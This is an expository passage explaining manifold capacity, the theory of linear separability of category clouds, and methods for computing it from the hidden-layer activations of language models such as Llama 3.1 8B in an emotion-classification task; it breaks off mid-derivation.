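# Manifold capacity as a measure of how separable task categories are in the hidden layers of language models

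## Categories as clouds of activations inside a language model

Manifold capacity measures how easily a linear classifier can tell apart the groups of internal activations that a neural network produces for different categories of input. Physicists and neuroscientists developed it to study perception, and researchers have since applied it to language models. Kirsanov, Chou and colleagues (2025) used it in *The Geometry of Prompting* to study what a prompt changes inside a model that sorts sentences into categories such as Joy and Fear.

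### From tokens to vectors

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It converts each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) describe the two main operations in each layer. For each token, attention computes a weighted sum of information from that token and the ones before it. A feedforward network then transforms each token's vector separately.

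Both operations add their output to the existing vector and leave the old contents in the sum. If $x_i^{l}$ is the vector of token $i$ after layer $l$, then

$$x_i^{l} = x_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + f_i^{l},$$

where $a_i^{l}$ is the output of attention and $f_i^{l}$ the output of the feedforward network. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. A hidden activation, in the sense that matters for manifold capacity, is the state of the residual stream for one token after one layer.

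Llama 3.1 8B, the Meta model in Kirsanov and colleagues' main experiments, has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions. After each layer, every token has an activation of 4,096 numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with 4,096 axes. A sentence of 20 tokens therefore yields 640 points. The individual axes have no special meaning because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, one could rotate the whole space, together with all the matrices that interact with it, without changing the model's behavior. This is one reason to study the points' positions relative to one another rather than single coordinates.

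The unembedding layer, the model's final linear map, follows the last layer and converts an activation into a score for each item in the vocabulary. The vocabulary of the Llama 3 family has about 128,000 items, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). To choose the next token, the model uses only the scores at the last position of the input. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), which studies a model with the same number of layers and dimensions, explains that only the last position has access to the whole input, because attention only runs backwards. Information about a sentence can therefore affect the answer only if it reaches the last token's activation.

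### One cloud per category

Suppose the task is to name the emotion in a sentence. Kirsanov and colleagues had another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, write sentences for five emotions: Joy, Sadness, Fear, Anger and Surprise. One of the Fear sentences is "Tomorrow's blood test results might reveal something I'm not prepared to handle." They told Claude not to name the emotion or use a close synonym, so the sentences in a category are less likely to resemble one another merely because they share a telltale word. The final set has 1,000 sentences, split into two halves with 100 sentences per emotion in each.

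Kirsanov and colleagues represented each sentence as a single point at each layer, using either the average of the activations over the sentence's tokens (the sentence embedding) or the activation of the prompt's final token (the last-token embedding). With either method, 500 sentences give 500 points at a given layer, and the labels divide these into five clouds of 100, called category manifolds. The next layer moves every point, so the same five categories form different clouds there, and one can follow them through all 32 layers.

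The labels determine which points belong to the same cloud. The sentence about the blood test also has the topic label Health and the intent label Literal. Grouping the sentences by topic would divide the same 500 points into five different clouds.

In mathematics, a manifold is a space that looks flat and continuous from close up, like the surface of a globe. A hundred separate points do not form such a space. The word came to language model research from vision research, where it fits better. When a face turns from left to right, the pattern of activity it causes on the retina changes smoothly. DiCarlo and Cox (2007), in *Untangling invariant object recognition*, describe the set of all patterns that one object can produce as a continuous curved surface. Experimenters record only samples from that surface. Chung and Abbott (2021), in *Neural population geometry*, accept that recorded "neural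 manifolds" are often not manifolds in the mathematical sense, because of neural noise and sparse sampling. They call such data point-cloud manifolds.

The analogy is looser for sentences. A language model's activations have no neural noise, and sentences have no obvious property that, like the angle of a face, could be varied smoothly to turn one fearful sentence into another. A continuous surface may or may not underlie the Fear cloud. Capacity can be measured either way, because Kirsanov and colleagues define a category manifold as the cloud of points that share a label.

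An activation depends on all the text before its token, so the same sentence produces a different point when a different prompt precedes it. The clouds are therefore useful for studying prompts. Kirsanov and colleagues compared three kinds. An instruction describes the task and lists the possible categories without giving examples. Demonstrations are labelled example sentences placed before the test sentence, and these experiments used between 1 and 40 of them. A soft prompt is a short series of vectors used in place of words. Gradient descent (step-by-step adjustment to reduce the error) fits these vectors to the task while the model's own parameters stay fixed.

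### Linear separability and untangling

Red and blue dots on a sheet of paper are linearly separable if a straight line can divide all the red dots from all the blue ones. Two sets shaped like interlocking crescents are not linearly separable even though they never touch, because any straight line with all of one crescent on one side also has part of the other on that side. A straight line can separate two sets only if the regions enclosed by a rubber band stretched around each set do not overlap.

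In three dimensions the line becomes a flat plane, and in 4,096 dimensions it becomes a hyperplane, which is the set of points $x$ that satisfy $w \cdot x + b = 0$ for some weight vector $w$ and offset $b$. The sign of $w \cdot x + b$ determines which side of the hyperplane a point lies on. We can divide five categories into two groups in several ways. For example, we can label Fear +1 and the other four emotions −1, or label Joy and Surprise +1 and the rest −1. Any such assignment of +1 or −1 to whole categories is a dichotomy, and a linear classifier succeeds at it if every point of every cloud falls on the correct side.

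Manifolds that are separate in a high-dimensional space can appear to overlap when plotted in fewer dimensions. DiCarlo and Cox illustrate this with five flat manifolds in seven dimensions. In some three-dimensional views the manifolds look tangled together, while in others a given manifold is clearly separate from the rest. A plot of activations in which Joy and Fear overlap therefore does not prove that they overlap in the full space.

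Unless 500 points in 4,096 dimensions lie in some exceptional position, a hyperplane can separate them into any two groups, including groups unrelated to the emotions. We therefore learn very little from the fact that the five clouds are separable in the full space. We learn more by reducing the number of dimensions and finding how few still suffice to separate the clouds, which is the idea behind capacity.

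Neuroscientists took an interest in linear separability because a single neuron could, in principle, make a linear decision by applying a threshold to a weighted sum of its inputs. DiCarlo and Cox considered two faces under changes of pose, position, size and lighting. In the roughly one million dimensions of the retina's output, the manifolds of the two faces resemble two sheets of paper crumpled up together. The manifolds do not intersect, so the retina's output contains the information needed to tell the faces apart, but no hyperplane can separate them. On their account, successive areas of the visual system transform the signal until a hyperplane can, a process they call untangling. As support, they cite the finding that linear classifiers could accurately decide an object's category from the firing rates of neurons in inferotemporal cortex, the highest of these areas, less than 300 milliseconds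 after an image appeared.

A deep network also transforms its input in stages, so the idea applies to it. Li, Sorscher and Sompolinsky (2024), in *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks*, report that in networks trained to recognise objects in photographs, the capacity of the object manifolds rises from early to late layers. Those networks learned a fixed list of objects, whereas Llama 3.1 8B learned to predict the next token and is given the five emotions as categories only in the prompt. Any untangling specific to those emotions would therefore also have to depend on the prompt.

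### Three linear readouts

A linear readout is any decoder whose output depends on a weighted sum of activations. Linear readouts differ in where their weights come from, and this difference matters a good deal in studies of language models.

Capacity refers to an ideal readout. Given the clouds and a dichotomy, the test is whether any set of weights would put every point on the correct side, even if the model contains no such decoder. The test covers only the given points. Li and colleagues caution that capacity does not directly indicate how well a classifier would do on new examples of the same categories. They regard the margin, the distance between the hyperplane and the nearest relevant points, as a better guide to that.

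A linear probe is a readout that a researcher trains on stored activations. The method goes back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), which reported that linear separability increased steadily with depth in the networks it examined. With language models, researchers typically place one probe after each layer and train it to predict a known property of the input, such as the number of lines in a piece of code, an example given in *LPASS* (2025), a paper on detecting security flaws in code. A probe's weights depend on the activations, the training examples and the training procedure. If a probe does badly on new sentences, the categories may be hard to separate, or the probe may have had too few examples to find the hyperplane that separates them.

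The unembedding layer is the readout that the model actually uses. Its weights form a matrix with one column per vocabulary item, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out. The score of an item is the product of its column with the last token's final activation. Write $u_{\text{Joy}}$ and $u_{\text{Fear}}$ for the columns of the two labels. The model prefers Joy to Fear when

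$$x \cdot (u_{\text{Joy}} - u_{\text{Fear}}) > 0,$$

so the boundary between the two answers is a hyperplane, and the difference between the columns fixes its direction. (A normalisation step rescales the activation beforehand, but multiplying every score by the same positive number cannot change which is larger.) This readout came out of training on next-token prediction over a vast range of text. It stays the same whatever the prompt, and it acts on the last layer only, whereas one can fit a probe or compute capacity at any layer.

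### What accuracy leaves open

Researchers usually judge a model on a classification task by counting its correct answers. Suppose a model has to choose between Joy and Fear and, for simplicity, that its final activations have only two dimensions, with the Joy points in a tight cluster on the left and the Fear points in a tight cluster on the right. A vertical line between the clusters would separate them perfectly. But if the unembedding layer's boundary is a horizontal line through the middle of both clusters, about half the answers will be wrong. If the clusters instead lay on top of each other, accuracy would still be about one half, but no line would do much better.

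Kirsanov and colleagues describe this distinction as one between representation quality and readout alignment. Representation quality concerns whether the activations allow the categories to be separated at all, and readout alignment is how well the directions of the unembedding layer match the directions that separate them. If the readout is misaligned, a new linear classifier on the existing activations would recover the correct answers, but if the categories are tangled, the activations themselves have to change. Kirsanov and colleagues argue that some of the failures they observed with demonstrations are cases of misaligned readout.

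The scoring rule makes accuracy even harder to interpret. An answer counted as correct only if the first token of the right label had the highest score in the vocabulary. If a model scored "Joy" above the other four emotions for every joyful sentence, but scored "Happy" higher still, its answers would all count as wrong, even though its activations distinguish joyful sentences from the rest.

High accuracy is easier to interpret, since it shows that the unembedding layer's own hyperplanes divide most of the points correctly, but only for the last token at the last layer. It doesn't show at what depth the categories became separable, or whether they did so because each cloud shrank or because the clouds moved farther apart. A set of probes could identify the depth. But Chung and Abbott note that representations with the same capacity for a task can have quite different geometry, so they consider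 geometric measures more precise than simple task-level probes.

Manifold capacity measures how separable the clouds are at any layer. It is the number of categories divided by the number of dimensions needed to separate them linearly, and calculating it does not involve the unembedding layer. The theory behind it also relates capacity to the size, dimension and arrangement of the clouds, so researchers can look for the geometric change behind a rise or fall in separability.

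## The theory: how many categories a linear classifier can separate

### Two points per dimension

The theory starts from the simplest possible category, a single point. With P points, each labelled +1 or −1, there are $2^P$ dichotomies, and a hyperplane in N dimensions can reproduce only some of them. Cover (1965), in *Geometrical and Statistical Properties of Systems of Linear Inequalities*, put the natural limit at two points per degree of freedom of the separating surface. A hyperplane through the origin has N adjustable weights, so its limit is 2N points. (Allowing an offset has the same effect as adding one dimension, which matters little when N is large.)

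The limit follows from an exact count. The number of dichotomies that some hyperplane through the origin can reproduce is

$$C(P,N) = 2\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\binom{P-1}{k}.$$

The formula holds wherever the points lie, as long as they are in general position, meaning that any N or fewer of them are linearly independent. Cover and Efron note that Steiner proved the underlying theorem in two and three dimensions in 1826, and that Schläfli later generalised it.

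One can derive the count by adding points one at a time. Suppose a hyperplane already separates P points in some way, and a new point arrives. If the hyperplane can be moved to pass exactly through the new point without disturbing the old labels, then a slight tilt in one direction gives the new point +1 and a slight tilt in the other gives it −1, so the old dichotomy yields two new ones. Otherwise it yields one. Forcing the hyperplane through the new point uses up one dimension of freedom, so $C(P,N-1)$ of the old dichotomies yield two. Therefore

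$$C(P+1,N) = C(P,N) + C(P,N-1),$$

which is the rule that builds Pascal's triangle, and the binomial coefficients follow.

Dividing by $2^P$ gives the probability that a random dichotomy is separable, which equals the probability of getting at most N − 1 heads in P − 1 tosses of a fair coin. When P = 2N, there are 2N − 1 tosses, so by symmetry this probability is exactly one half. With N or fewer points it is 1, because at most N − 1 tosses cannot produce N heads.

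The coin tosses also explain why the limit becomes sharp as N grows. In 10 dimensions, a random dichotomy of 15 points is separable about 91% of the time, and one of 25 points about 15% of the time. In 100 dimensions, with the same ratios of points to dimensions (150 and 250 points), the probabilities are more than 99.9% and less than 0.1%. The share of heads tends to get closer to one half as the number of tosses increases, so the probability of separation approaches a step from 1 to 0 at P/N = 2, which is the capacity of single points.

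In the late 1980s the physicist Elizabeth Gardner reached the same value by another route, which turned out to extend to whole categories. She considered the volume of all weight vectors that classify every point correctly. Each added point rules out some of them, and at capacity the volume shrinks to zero. Her method also covers a stricter task in which every point must lie at least a margin κ from the hyperplane. For random points the capacity $\alpha_0(\kappa)$ satisfies

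$$\frac{1}{\alpha_0(\kappa)} = \int_{-\infty}^{\kappa} (\kappa-t)^2\, \frac{e^{-t^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,dt,$$

where a margin of 1 equals the typical distance of a random point from a random hyperplane. At κ = 0 the integral covers half of a bell curve with variance 1, so it equals 1/2 and the capacity is 2, in agreement with Cover. At κ = 1 the integral is about 1.92 and the capacity drops to 0.52.

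The inverse of capacity, N/P, is the number of dimensions each category needs. A category that is a single point needs half a dimension, or nearly two if the classifier must keep a margin of 1.

### One label for a whole cloud

*Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds* (Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky, 2017) replaces the points with manifolds. Each of the P manifolds in N dimensions receives a random label, +1 or −1 with equal probability, which applies to all its points.

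The transition remains sharp after this change. When P and N are both large, there is a critical ratio below which random labels are almost always separable and above which they almost never are. Cohen, Chung and colleagues (2020), in *Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks*, call this ratio the classification capacity, which is the α of manifold capacity. Theorists usually imagine fixing N and adding manifolds until separation fails. With a fixed set of categories, such as five emotions, one can instead reduce the number of dimensions until half the dichotomies can no longer be separated. That number of dimensions is the critical dimension N*, and α = P/N*.

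Capacity can't exceed 2 under these conditions. Any hyperplane that separates the manifolds also separates one point chosen from each, so manifolds are never easier to separate than P single points. Capacity equals 2 when every manifold is a single point, which in a language model would mean, for example, that all fearful sentences produced the same activation.

At the other extreme, suppose the labels mean nothing and each manifold is just M points picked at random from a common pool. There are now MP points. They don't have independent labels, because the M points of a manifold share one, but this makes no difference. Reflecting a random point through the origin gives another, equally likely random point, and it has the same effect as flipping the point's label, so every pattern of labels is equally hard. The MP points are therefore separable as long as MP < 2N, and the capacity is

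$$\alpha = \frac{2}{M}.$$

Cohen and colleagues use the two values as bounds on the capacity of clouds with M points each, $2/M \le \alpha \le 2$. For five emotions with 100 sentences each, as in Kirsanov and colleagues' experiment, the bounds are 0.02 and 2. A linear classifier would need about 250 dimensions to separate five clouds of 100 unstructured points, and two or three to separate five single points.

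The lower value is better understood as a benchmark than as an absolute floor. In an earlier paper, Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky (2015), in *Linear Readout of Object Manifolds*, worked out the capacity of line segments. Separating a segment amounts to separating its two endpoints, so M = 2 and the benchmark is 1. If R is half the length of the segment relative to the distance of its centre from the origin, then

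$$\frac{1}{\alpha} = \frac12 + \frac{2}{\pi}\arctan R.$$

At R = 0 this gives a capacity of 2, the known value for points. At R = 1 the two endpoints are statistically independent and the capacity is 1. As the segments lengthen further, the capacity falls toward 2/3, because distant endpoints on opposite sides of a centre are harder to keep on the same side of the separating hyperplane than two unrelated points.

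The true lower limit on capacity comes from very long segments, or flat manifolds that extend without limit in D directions. Such a manifold lies on one side of a hyperplane only if the two are parallel, so the weight vector must be perpendicular to all D directions. For P manifolds this uses up PD dimensions, leaving N − PD in which to separate the P centres. Setting P = 2(N − PD) gives a capacity of 1/(D + 1/2). A cloud of 100 points spans at most 99 dimensions, so its lower limit is about 0.01, half of the benchmark.

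Adding more sentences to each category, which raises M, can lower the capacity even if nothing in the model changes, so capacities are comparable only between clouds with similar numbers of points. Cohen and colleagues corrected for this by dividing the capacity by 2/M, the value for random points. On that scale, capacity in AlexNet, an image-recognition network, rose from about the random-point level for the input pixels to roughly ten times that level in the last layers.

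### Anchor points

Real categories fall somewhere between the two extremes, depending on the size and shape of their clouds. To work out where, Chung and colleagues looked at which points of a manifold determine the position of the hyperplane.

With single points, the hyperplane that leaves the widest margin depends only on the points nearest to it, the support vectors. The rest could move a little without affecting it. The weight vector **w** is a weighted sum of the support vectors, each multiplied by its label. For manifolds, Chung and colleagues showed that the same sum needs at most one point from each:

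$$\mathbf{w} = \sum_{\mu=1}^{P} \lambda_\mu\, y^\mu\, \tilde{\mathbf{x}}^\mu, \qquad \lambda_\mu \ge 0.$$

Here $y^\mu$ is the label of manifold μ, and $\tilde{\mathbf{x}}^\mu$ is its anchor point. The best hyperplane would not change if each of the P manifolds were reduced to its anchor point.

The location of the anchor point depends on how the manifold meets the margin plane, which is parallel to the hyperplane and one margin away from it. A manifold that lies wholly beyond this plane has $\lambda_\mu = 0$ and contributes nothing. If the manifold touches the plane at a single point, that point is the anchor. A cloud of points can also meet the plane along an edge or a face of the region it encloses, and then the anchor is a weighted average of the points at the corners of that edge or face. In the extreme case, the whole manifold lies in the plane and the anchor is somewhere in its interior.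 An anchor point of the Fear cloud therefore need not be the activation of any sentence.

A manifold's anchor point also isn't fixed. It can change with each new dichotomy and each new arrangement of the other manifolds. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with photographs of vases. The anchor point for separating vases from cabbages differs from the one for separating vases from birdhouses. The theory therefore works with the whole distribution of anchor points.

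To find this distribution, we consider a single manifold and replace the influence of all the others with random numbers.

1. Describe each point S of the manifold by D + 1 coordinates, one for the direction of its centre and D for the directions in which the manifold varies.
2. Draw a vector T of D + 1 independent standard normal numbers. It represents the part of the weight vector, as this manifold meets it, that comes from the other manifolds' anchor points. With many randomly oriented manifolds, their combined contribution is close to Gaussian.
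3. Check whether T already puts every point on the correct side, that is, whether T · S ≥ 0 for all S. If so, the manifold needs no correction.
4. If not, find the nearest vector V that does. The difference V − T is a positive multiple of one point of the manifold or of a mix of its points, and this is the anchor point for the given T.
5. Repeat with many random T and average the squared length of the correction.

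The average is the inverse capacity,

$$\frac{1}{\alpha} = \left\langle \min_{V} \|V-T\|^2 \right\rangle_T .$$

Chung and colleagues fix the squared length of the weight vector at $N$. In a large system, the contributions of different manifolds to this vector are nearly uncorrelated, so their squared lengths add up to $P$ times the average correction. Setting this sum equal to $N$ gives the formula. For a single point, $T$ is one number. The correction is zero when $T$ is positive and $T^2$ when $T$ is negative, so the average is 1/2 and the capacity is again 2.

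### Effective radius and effective dimension

The anchor points provide a measure of a cloud's size and dimension that counts only what matters for separation. Take the distance from the origin to the manifold's centre as the unit of length, and write $\tilde{s}$ for the displacement of an anchor point from the centre. The effective radius is its root-mean-square length:

$$R^2 = \left\langle \|\tilde{s}\|^2 \right\rangle .$$

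An effective radius of 0.5 means that the anchor points are typically half as far from the centre as the centre is from the origin. Doubling all activations would not change the effective radius.

The effective dimension uses the angle between the anchor point and the random vector. If t denotes the D components of T along the manifold's own directions, and $\hat{s}$ the direction of $\tilde{s}$, then

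$$D_{\text{eff}} = \left\langle (t\cdot\hat{s})^2 \right\rangle .$$

For a small ball, the anchor point always lies directly opposite t, so the product is the squared length of t, which averages D. For a thin needle, the anchor point lies near one of the two tips whichever way t points. Only the component of t along the needle then affects the product, so the effective dimension is close to 1 even if the needle is slightly thick in a hundred other directions.

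The effective dimension can be much smaller than the nominal dimension. Chung and colleagues calculated that a small ellipsoid with 10 long axes and 190 axes a tenth as long has an effective dimension of about 14. They also considered one class of photographs in the last layer of GoogLeNet, another image network, where the class varied in all 1,023 available directions. A small ellipsoid with axes in the same proportions had an effective dimension of about 15.

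These numbers depend on size as well as shape. Enlarging the ellipsoid without moving its centre raises the effective dimension towards 200. The short axes of a small cloud barely constrain where a separating hyperplane can go, but those of a large enough cloud do. Chung and colleagues describe the anchor geometry as a relation between signal (the distance of the centre from the origin) and noise (the variability around the centre). The effective dimension can therefore fall because a cloud has become smaller relative to its distance from the origin, even if its proportions stay the same.

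### The capacity of a ball

For a ball, radius and dimension are all there is to the shape, and the average over T becomes an explicit formula. With no margin, the inverse capacity of balls of radius R in D dimensions is

$$\frac{1}{\alpha} = \int_0^\infty\! dt\,\chi_D(t)\left[\int_{-t/R}^{tR}\! Dt_0\,\frac{(tR-t_0)^2}{1+R^2} + \int_{-\infty}^{-t/R}\! Dt_0\,(t_0^2+t^2)\right].$$

Here t is the length of a D-dimensional Gaussian vector and $\chi_D$ is its probability density, while $t_0$, the component of T along the centre, is averaged over the standard normal distribution. The first inner integral covers balls that touch the hyperplane, and the second covers balls that lie entirely within it. Balls that do not touch the hyperplane contribute nothing. For D = 1 the formula reduces to the line-segment case above. For R = 1, Chung and colleagues' 2015 paper gives the exact result α = 2/(D +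 1) in every dimension.

In high dimensions the formula simplifies. The weight vector has a component of about 1 along each of the ball's D directions, so the ball's extent towards the hyperplane is about $R\sqrt{D}$. Keeping the ball on one side is then much like keeping its centre at that distance, and Gardner's result for points with a margin applies:

$$\alpha \approx \alpha_0\!\left(\frac{R\sqrt{D}}{\sqrt{1+R^2}}\right).$$

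The denominator corrects for the greater length of points away from the centre. The approximation requires D to be large, though Chung and colleagues find that about 5 is enough in practice, and R to be much smaller than $\sqrt{D}$. If in addition $R\sqrt{D}$ is much larger than 1, it reduces to

$$\alpha \approx \frac{1 + R^{-2}}{D},$$

which is the version that Li and colleagues quote.

For balls with R = 1 and D = 19, the exact capacity is 2/20 = 0.1, so 100 such categories need about 1,000 dimensions, while 100 single points would need 50. The margin in the first approximation is $\sqrt{19}/\sqrt{2} \approx 3.08$, which gives a capacity of 0.095. The short formula gives 2/19 ≈ 0.105. Both approximations are within about 5% of the exact value.

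Halving the radius raises the first approximation to about 0.21. The short formula gives 0.26, which is too high because $R\sqrt{D}$ is only 2.2, no longer much larger than 1. Cutting the dimension from 19 to 9 at the original radius would have nearly the same effect, giving an exact capacity of 2/10 = 0.2. So we can't tell from a doubling of capacity alone whether the clouds became smaller or lower-dimensional.

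High-dimensional clouds must be very compact to be easily separable. A ball in 100 dimensions reaches a capacity of about 0.5 only if its radius is at most a tenth of the distance from its centre to the origin.

Few clouds of activations are balls, but Chung and colleagues showed that a general manifold has about the same capacity as a ball with the same effective radius and dimension, as long as the effective dimension is not too small. We can check this with the unstructured clouds from earlier. According to Cohen and colleagues, M random points have an effective radius of $\sqrt{\pi-1} \approx 1.46$ and an effective dimension of about 0.73M. For M = 100, the effective dimension is about 73 and the short formula gives a capacity of 0.02, which matches the 2/M from counting points.

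Cohen and colleagues also tested the theory on trained image networks, using 50 classes of photographs and 4,096 randomly chosen units per layer. The predicted capacities agreed well with those they measured directly by attempting the separations. The effective dimension fell from above 80 in the pixels to about 20 in the last feature layer of AlexNet, and the radius fell from above 1.4 to 0.8. When they replaced the clouds with balls of the same radius and dimension, the capacity stayed nearly the same. When they held the radius at its pixel value and let only the dimension change, the balls still had 90% of the full capacity in early layers and 55% in the last ones, so most of the improvement came from the fall in dimension.

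### Five emotions and the assumptions of the theory

The agreement in image networks is encouraging, but those tests used ten times as many categories as the five in Kirsanov and colleagues' emotion task. The theory is exact only when the number of categories P and the number of dimensions N both go to infinity while their ratio, and the dimension of each manifold, stay fixed. Llama 3.1 8B has plenty of dimensions (4,096), but five is a small number of categories. Cohen and colleagues found that measured capacity depended modestly on the number of categories and appeared to level off at around 50.

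Five single points have 32 dichotomies. By Cover's formula, 10 of them are separable in two dimensions, 22 in three, 30 in four and all 32 in five. The separable fraction changes gradually, with no sharp drop from 1 to 0. It crosses one half between two and three dimensions, so the convention for reading off N* can shift the capacity noticeably, between 5/2 (2.5) and 5/3 (1.67). The problem is less severe for larger clouds, whose critical dimension may be in the tens or hundreds, but averages over five manifolds still fluctuate more than averages over fifty. The Gaussian vector T is also harder to justify when it represents only four other clouds.

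A researcher can assign random labels to five emotions as easily as to fifty, so the assumption holds by construction, but the resulting dichotomies are not the task that the model performs. Of the 32 dichotomies, 20 split the emotions two against three, for example Joy and Fear against the rest. The model only has to give the right emotion the highest of five scores, which can be much easier. For example, if five tight clouds sit at the corners of a regular pentagon in a plane, five linear scores, each increasing toward a different corner, identify every cloud correctly. Yet no straight line can separate two non-adjacent corners from the other three. Capacity would count those dichotomies as failures, although the model's task doesn't require them.

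The actual task is closer to separating one emotion from the other four, where the labels are only mildly unbalanced. Chung and colleagues show that unbalanced labels can raise capacity a good deal if the hyperplane can have an offset, but the gain shrinks as the manifolds grow.

The theory's assumption that the manifolds' centres and directions of variation are all independent Gaussian vectors is the one most clearly at odds with a language model. Activations from the same prompt template are likely to have a large component in common, which makes the centres correlated. The manifolds probably share directions of variation too. For example, sentences about health occur under more than one emotion, so several manifolds may well vary along the direction that distinguishes these sentences from those about other topics. Correlated centres generally lower capacity, while shared directions of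 variation can raise it.

Cohen and colleagues handled correlated centres by removing the few directions the centres shared and applying the theory to what was left. The number of removed directions must be much smaller than P, which is hardly possible with P = 5 because five centres span at most five dimensions. Li and colleagues point to later work that relaxes the assumption of independence, but only to allow Gaussian correlations among both centres and directions of variation.

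The other idealisations matter less. The derivation assumes that all manifolds have the same shape, but when shapes differ, one can average their inverse capacities. It also assumes that a manifold's dimension is small relative to N, but this doesn't seem to be a strict requirement, since the theory matched simulations of the GoogLeNet ellipsoids, which filled nearly the whole space.

The definition of capacity doesn't depend on these assumptions. With five clouds, one can still reduce the number of dimensions, test all the dichotomies and find the number of dimensions at which half of them fail. The assumptions are needed to derive an effective radius and dimension from that number. With five correlated categories, this derivation is approximate, but it can be checked by direct measurement.

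## Computing capacity from a model's activations

A researcher can compute capacity from stored activations in two ways, neither of which assumes anything about how the clouds arose. The first applies the definition directly, projecting the data onto fewer and fewer random dimensions until separation fails. The second, called GLUE, replaces this search with an average over random vectors (Chou, Kim and colleagues, 2024, *Geometry Linked to Untangling Efficiency Reveals Structure and Computation in Neural Populations*).

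### From prompts to labelled points

To measure the capacity of the five emotions when the model has received an instruction, we run the model once on each of the 500 test sentences, with the same instruction in front, and save the residual stream after every layer. In Kirsanov and colleagues' template, the test sentence follows the word "Text:" and the prompt ends with "Category:", where the model would give its answer. Demonstrations repeat these two lines with a label after "Category:". As a control, the researchers also ran each sentence in the template with nothing before it.

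The sentence embedding averages activations over the sentence's own tokens and leaves out those of the surrounding prompt. The average therefore covers the same words under every prompt, and any difference between prompts comes from what attention carried over from the earlier text. Kirsanov and colleagues expect the properties of single words to cancel in the average, while a property of the whole sentence, such as its emotion, survives. This is a hypothesis, and it probably fits some sentences badly. If only the last few words of a sentence reveal fear, most of the activations in the average come before those words and cannot reflect them.

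The last-token embedding uses a single token, without averaging. That token is part of the closing "Category:", which is the same for every sentence, so all 500 points coincide before the first layer. They move apart only as attention brings in information about the sentences. We should therefore expect low capacity in the earliest layers, even if the sentence's own tokens already contain information about its emotion.

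For one prompt, the last-token embeddings at all 32 layers total about 66 million numbers, which a laptop can hold in memory. Prompts with demonstrations require more runs because the result also depends on which examples come before the input. Kirsanov and colleagues drew three sets of examples for each number of demonstrations and averaged the results.

A model that reasons in writing before it answers has no single natural last token. In *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chun, Polo and Chung (2026) had the model write its reasoning in a fixed format and stored the activation at the same marker in each text. Their 256 points therefore come from the same stage of 256 different problems. They grouped the points into two categories by the correct value of one intermediate result, such as true or false.

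In each case, the result for one layer is a table with one row per input, one column per dimension, and a column of category labels. The rest of the computation uses only this table.

### Choosing the dichotomies

A hyperplane through the origin that solves a dichotomy also solves it with the +1 and −1 labels swapped, so only 16 of the 32 dichotomies for five categories are distinct. The older theory draws from all of them at random. Kirsanov and colleagues use only the five that separate one category from the rest, and Chou and colleagues do the same in all their analyses.

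Once we have chosen a dichotomy, we can simplify it by multiplying each activation by its label. This leaves the points labelled +1 where they are and reflects those labelled −1 through the origin. A weight vector w solves the dichotomy if w · x is positive for every signed point x, so the signed points must all lie on the same side of the hyperplane.

### Projecting onto random subspaces

N* is the number of dimensions needed to separate the clouds when we choose the dimensions at random. If we could pick them ourselves, one would always be enough, because any weight vector that separates the clouds defines a line, and the clouds stay apart when we project them onto it.

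To estimate it by simulation, we proceed as follows.

1. Pick a number of dimensions n. Fill a matrix of n rows and 4,096 columns with random normal numbers, and multiply every activation by it. Each sentence now has n numbers.
2. Draw one of the chosen dichotomies and test whether a hyperplane through the origin separates the projected points. A support vector machine, an algorithm that looks for the separating hyperplane with the widest margin, can do this.
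3. Repeat with new random matrices and record the fraction of successes, p(n).
4. Vary n to find where p(n) crosses one half.

The probability p(n) never falls as n increases, so we can find the crossing by repeatedly halving the range of n, which takes 12 steps for 4,096 dimensions. With 50 repetitions per step, as in some of Chou and colleagues' simulations, a single prompt requires 600 separability tests per layer, or about 19,000 for all 32 layers.

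Chou and colleagues take N* to be the smallest n for which p(n) is at least one half, while Kirsanov and colleagues use the inflection point, where the curve is steepest. The two rules give the same result if the curve rises symmetrically. For 500 unstructured points, Cover's coin-tossing formula gives a success rate of about 16% in 239 dimensions, 50% in 250 and 84% in 261, so N* is 250 by either rule.

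### The cone formula

Chou and colleagues found a formula for N* that needs no projections. Imagine a ray from the origin through each signed point, and fill in everything between the rays. The result is the cone V, which consists of all sums of the signed points with non-negative weights. Then

$$N^* = \left\langle \|\Pi_V(t)\|^2 \right\rangle_t ,$$

where t is a vector of N independent standard normal numbers and $\Pi_V(t)$ is the point of the cone nearest to t. In practice we draw a dichotomy and a vector t, find the nearest point with a standard solver for quadratic programs, and square its distance from the origin. Chou and colleagues average over 200 such draws. Dividing P by the average gives the capacity. (Their methods section prints the formula for capacity without the factor P, but the supplement and the pseudocode include it.)

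The simplest case is a set of 500 signed points that are all perpendicular to one another, so we can use them as axes. The point of the cone nearest to t then has the same coordinates as t, except that negative ones are replaced by zero. Each coordinate of t is a standard normal number, which has an average square of 1 and is positive half the time, so each axis contributes one half on average and N* is 250. Single draws have a standard deviation of 25, so an average over 200 draws has a standard error of about 1.8, less than 1% of N*.

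Subtracting $\Pi_V(t)$ from t leaves a vector with every signed point on the negative side of its hyperplane or on the hyperplane itself, and no shorter correction achieves this. Reversing the sign of this vector gives a solution to the dichotomy. N* is therefore the average squared length of the smallest correction that turns random weights into correct ones, much as in Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky's theory. GLUE, however, computes the correction from all five clouds at once, in their actual positions and with the labels we chose, so it does not need to assume Gaussian correlations or random labels. The solver also returns the weight of each sentence in the nearest point, which gives the anchor points.

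Multiplying an activation by a positive number doesn't change N*, because the activation stays on the same ray and the cone stays the same. We may therefore scale all activations to the same length. Adding dimensions in which every activation is zero doesn't change N* either, because only the part of t in the space spanned by the activations matters. For 500 activations, that space has at most 500 dimensions, whether the model has 4,096 or 2,304. Stretching individual axes, for example by rescaling every dimension to the same variance, does change the angles between the rays and therefore N*.

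### Two classes in a plane

With two classes in a plane we can work out the average by hand. Seen from the origin, each class is a fan of directions that extends an angle s to either side of its centre, and the centres are an angle ψ apart. If the labels are opposite, reflecting one class through the origin brings its centre to within 180° − ψ of the other. Adding the spread at both ends, the signed points span a wedge of

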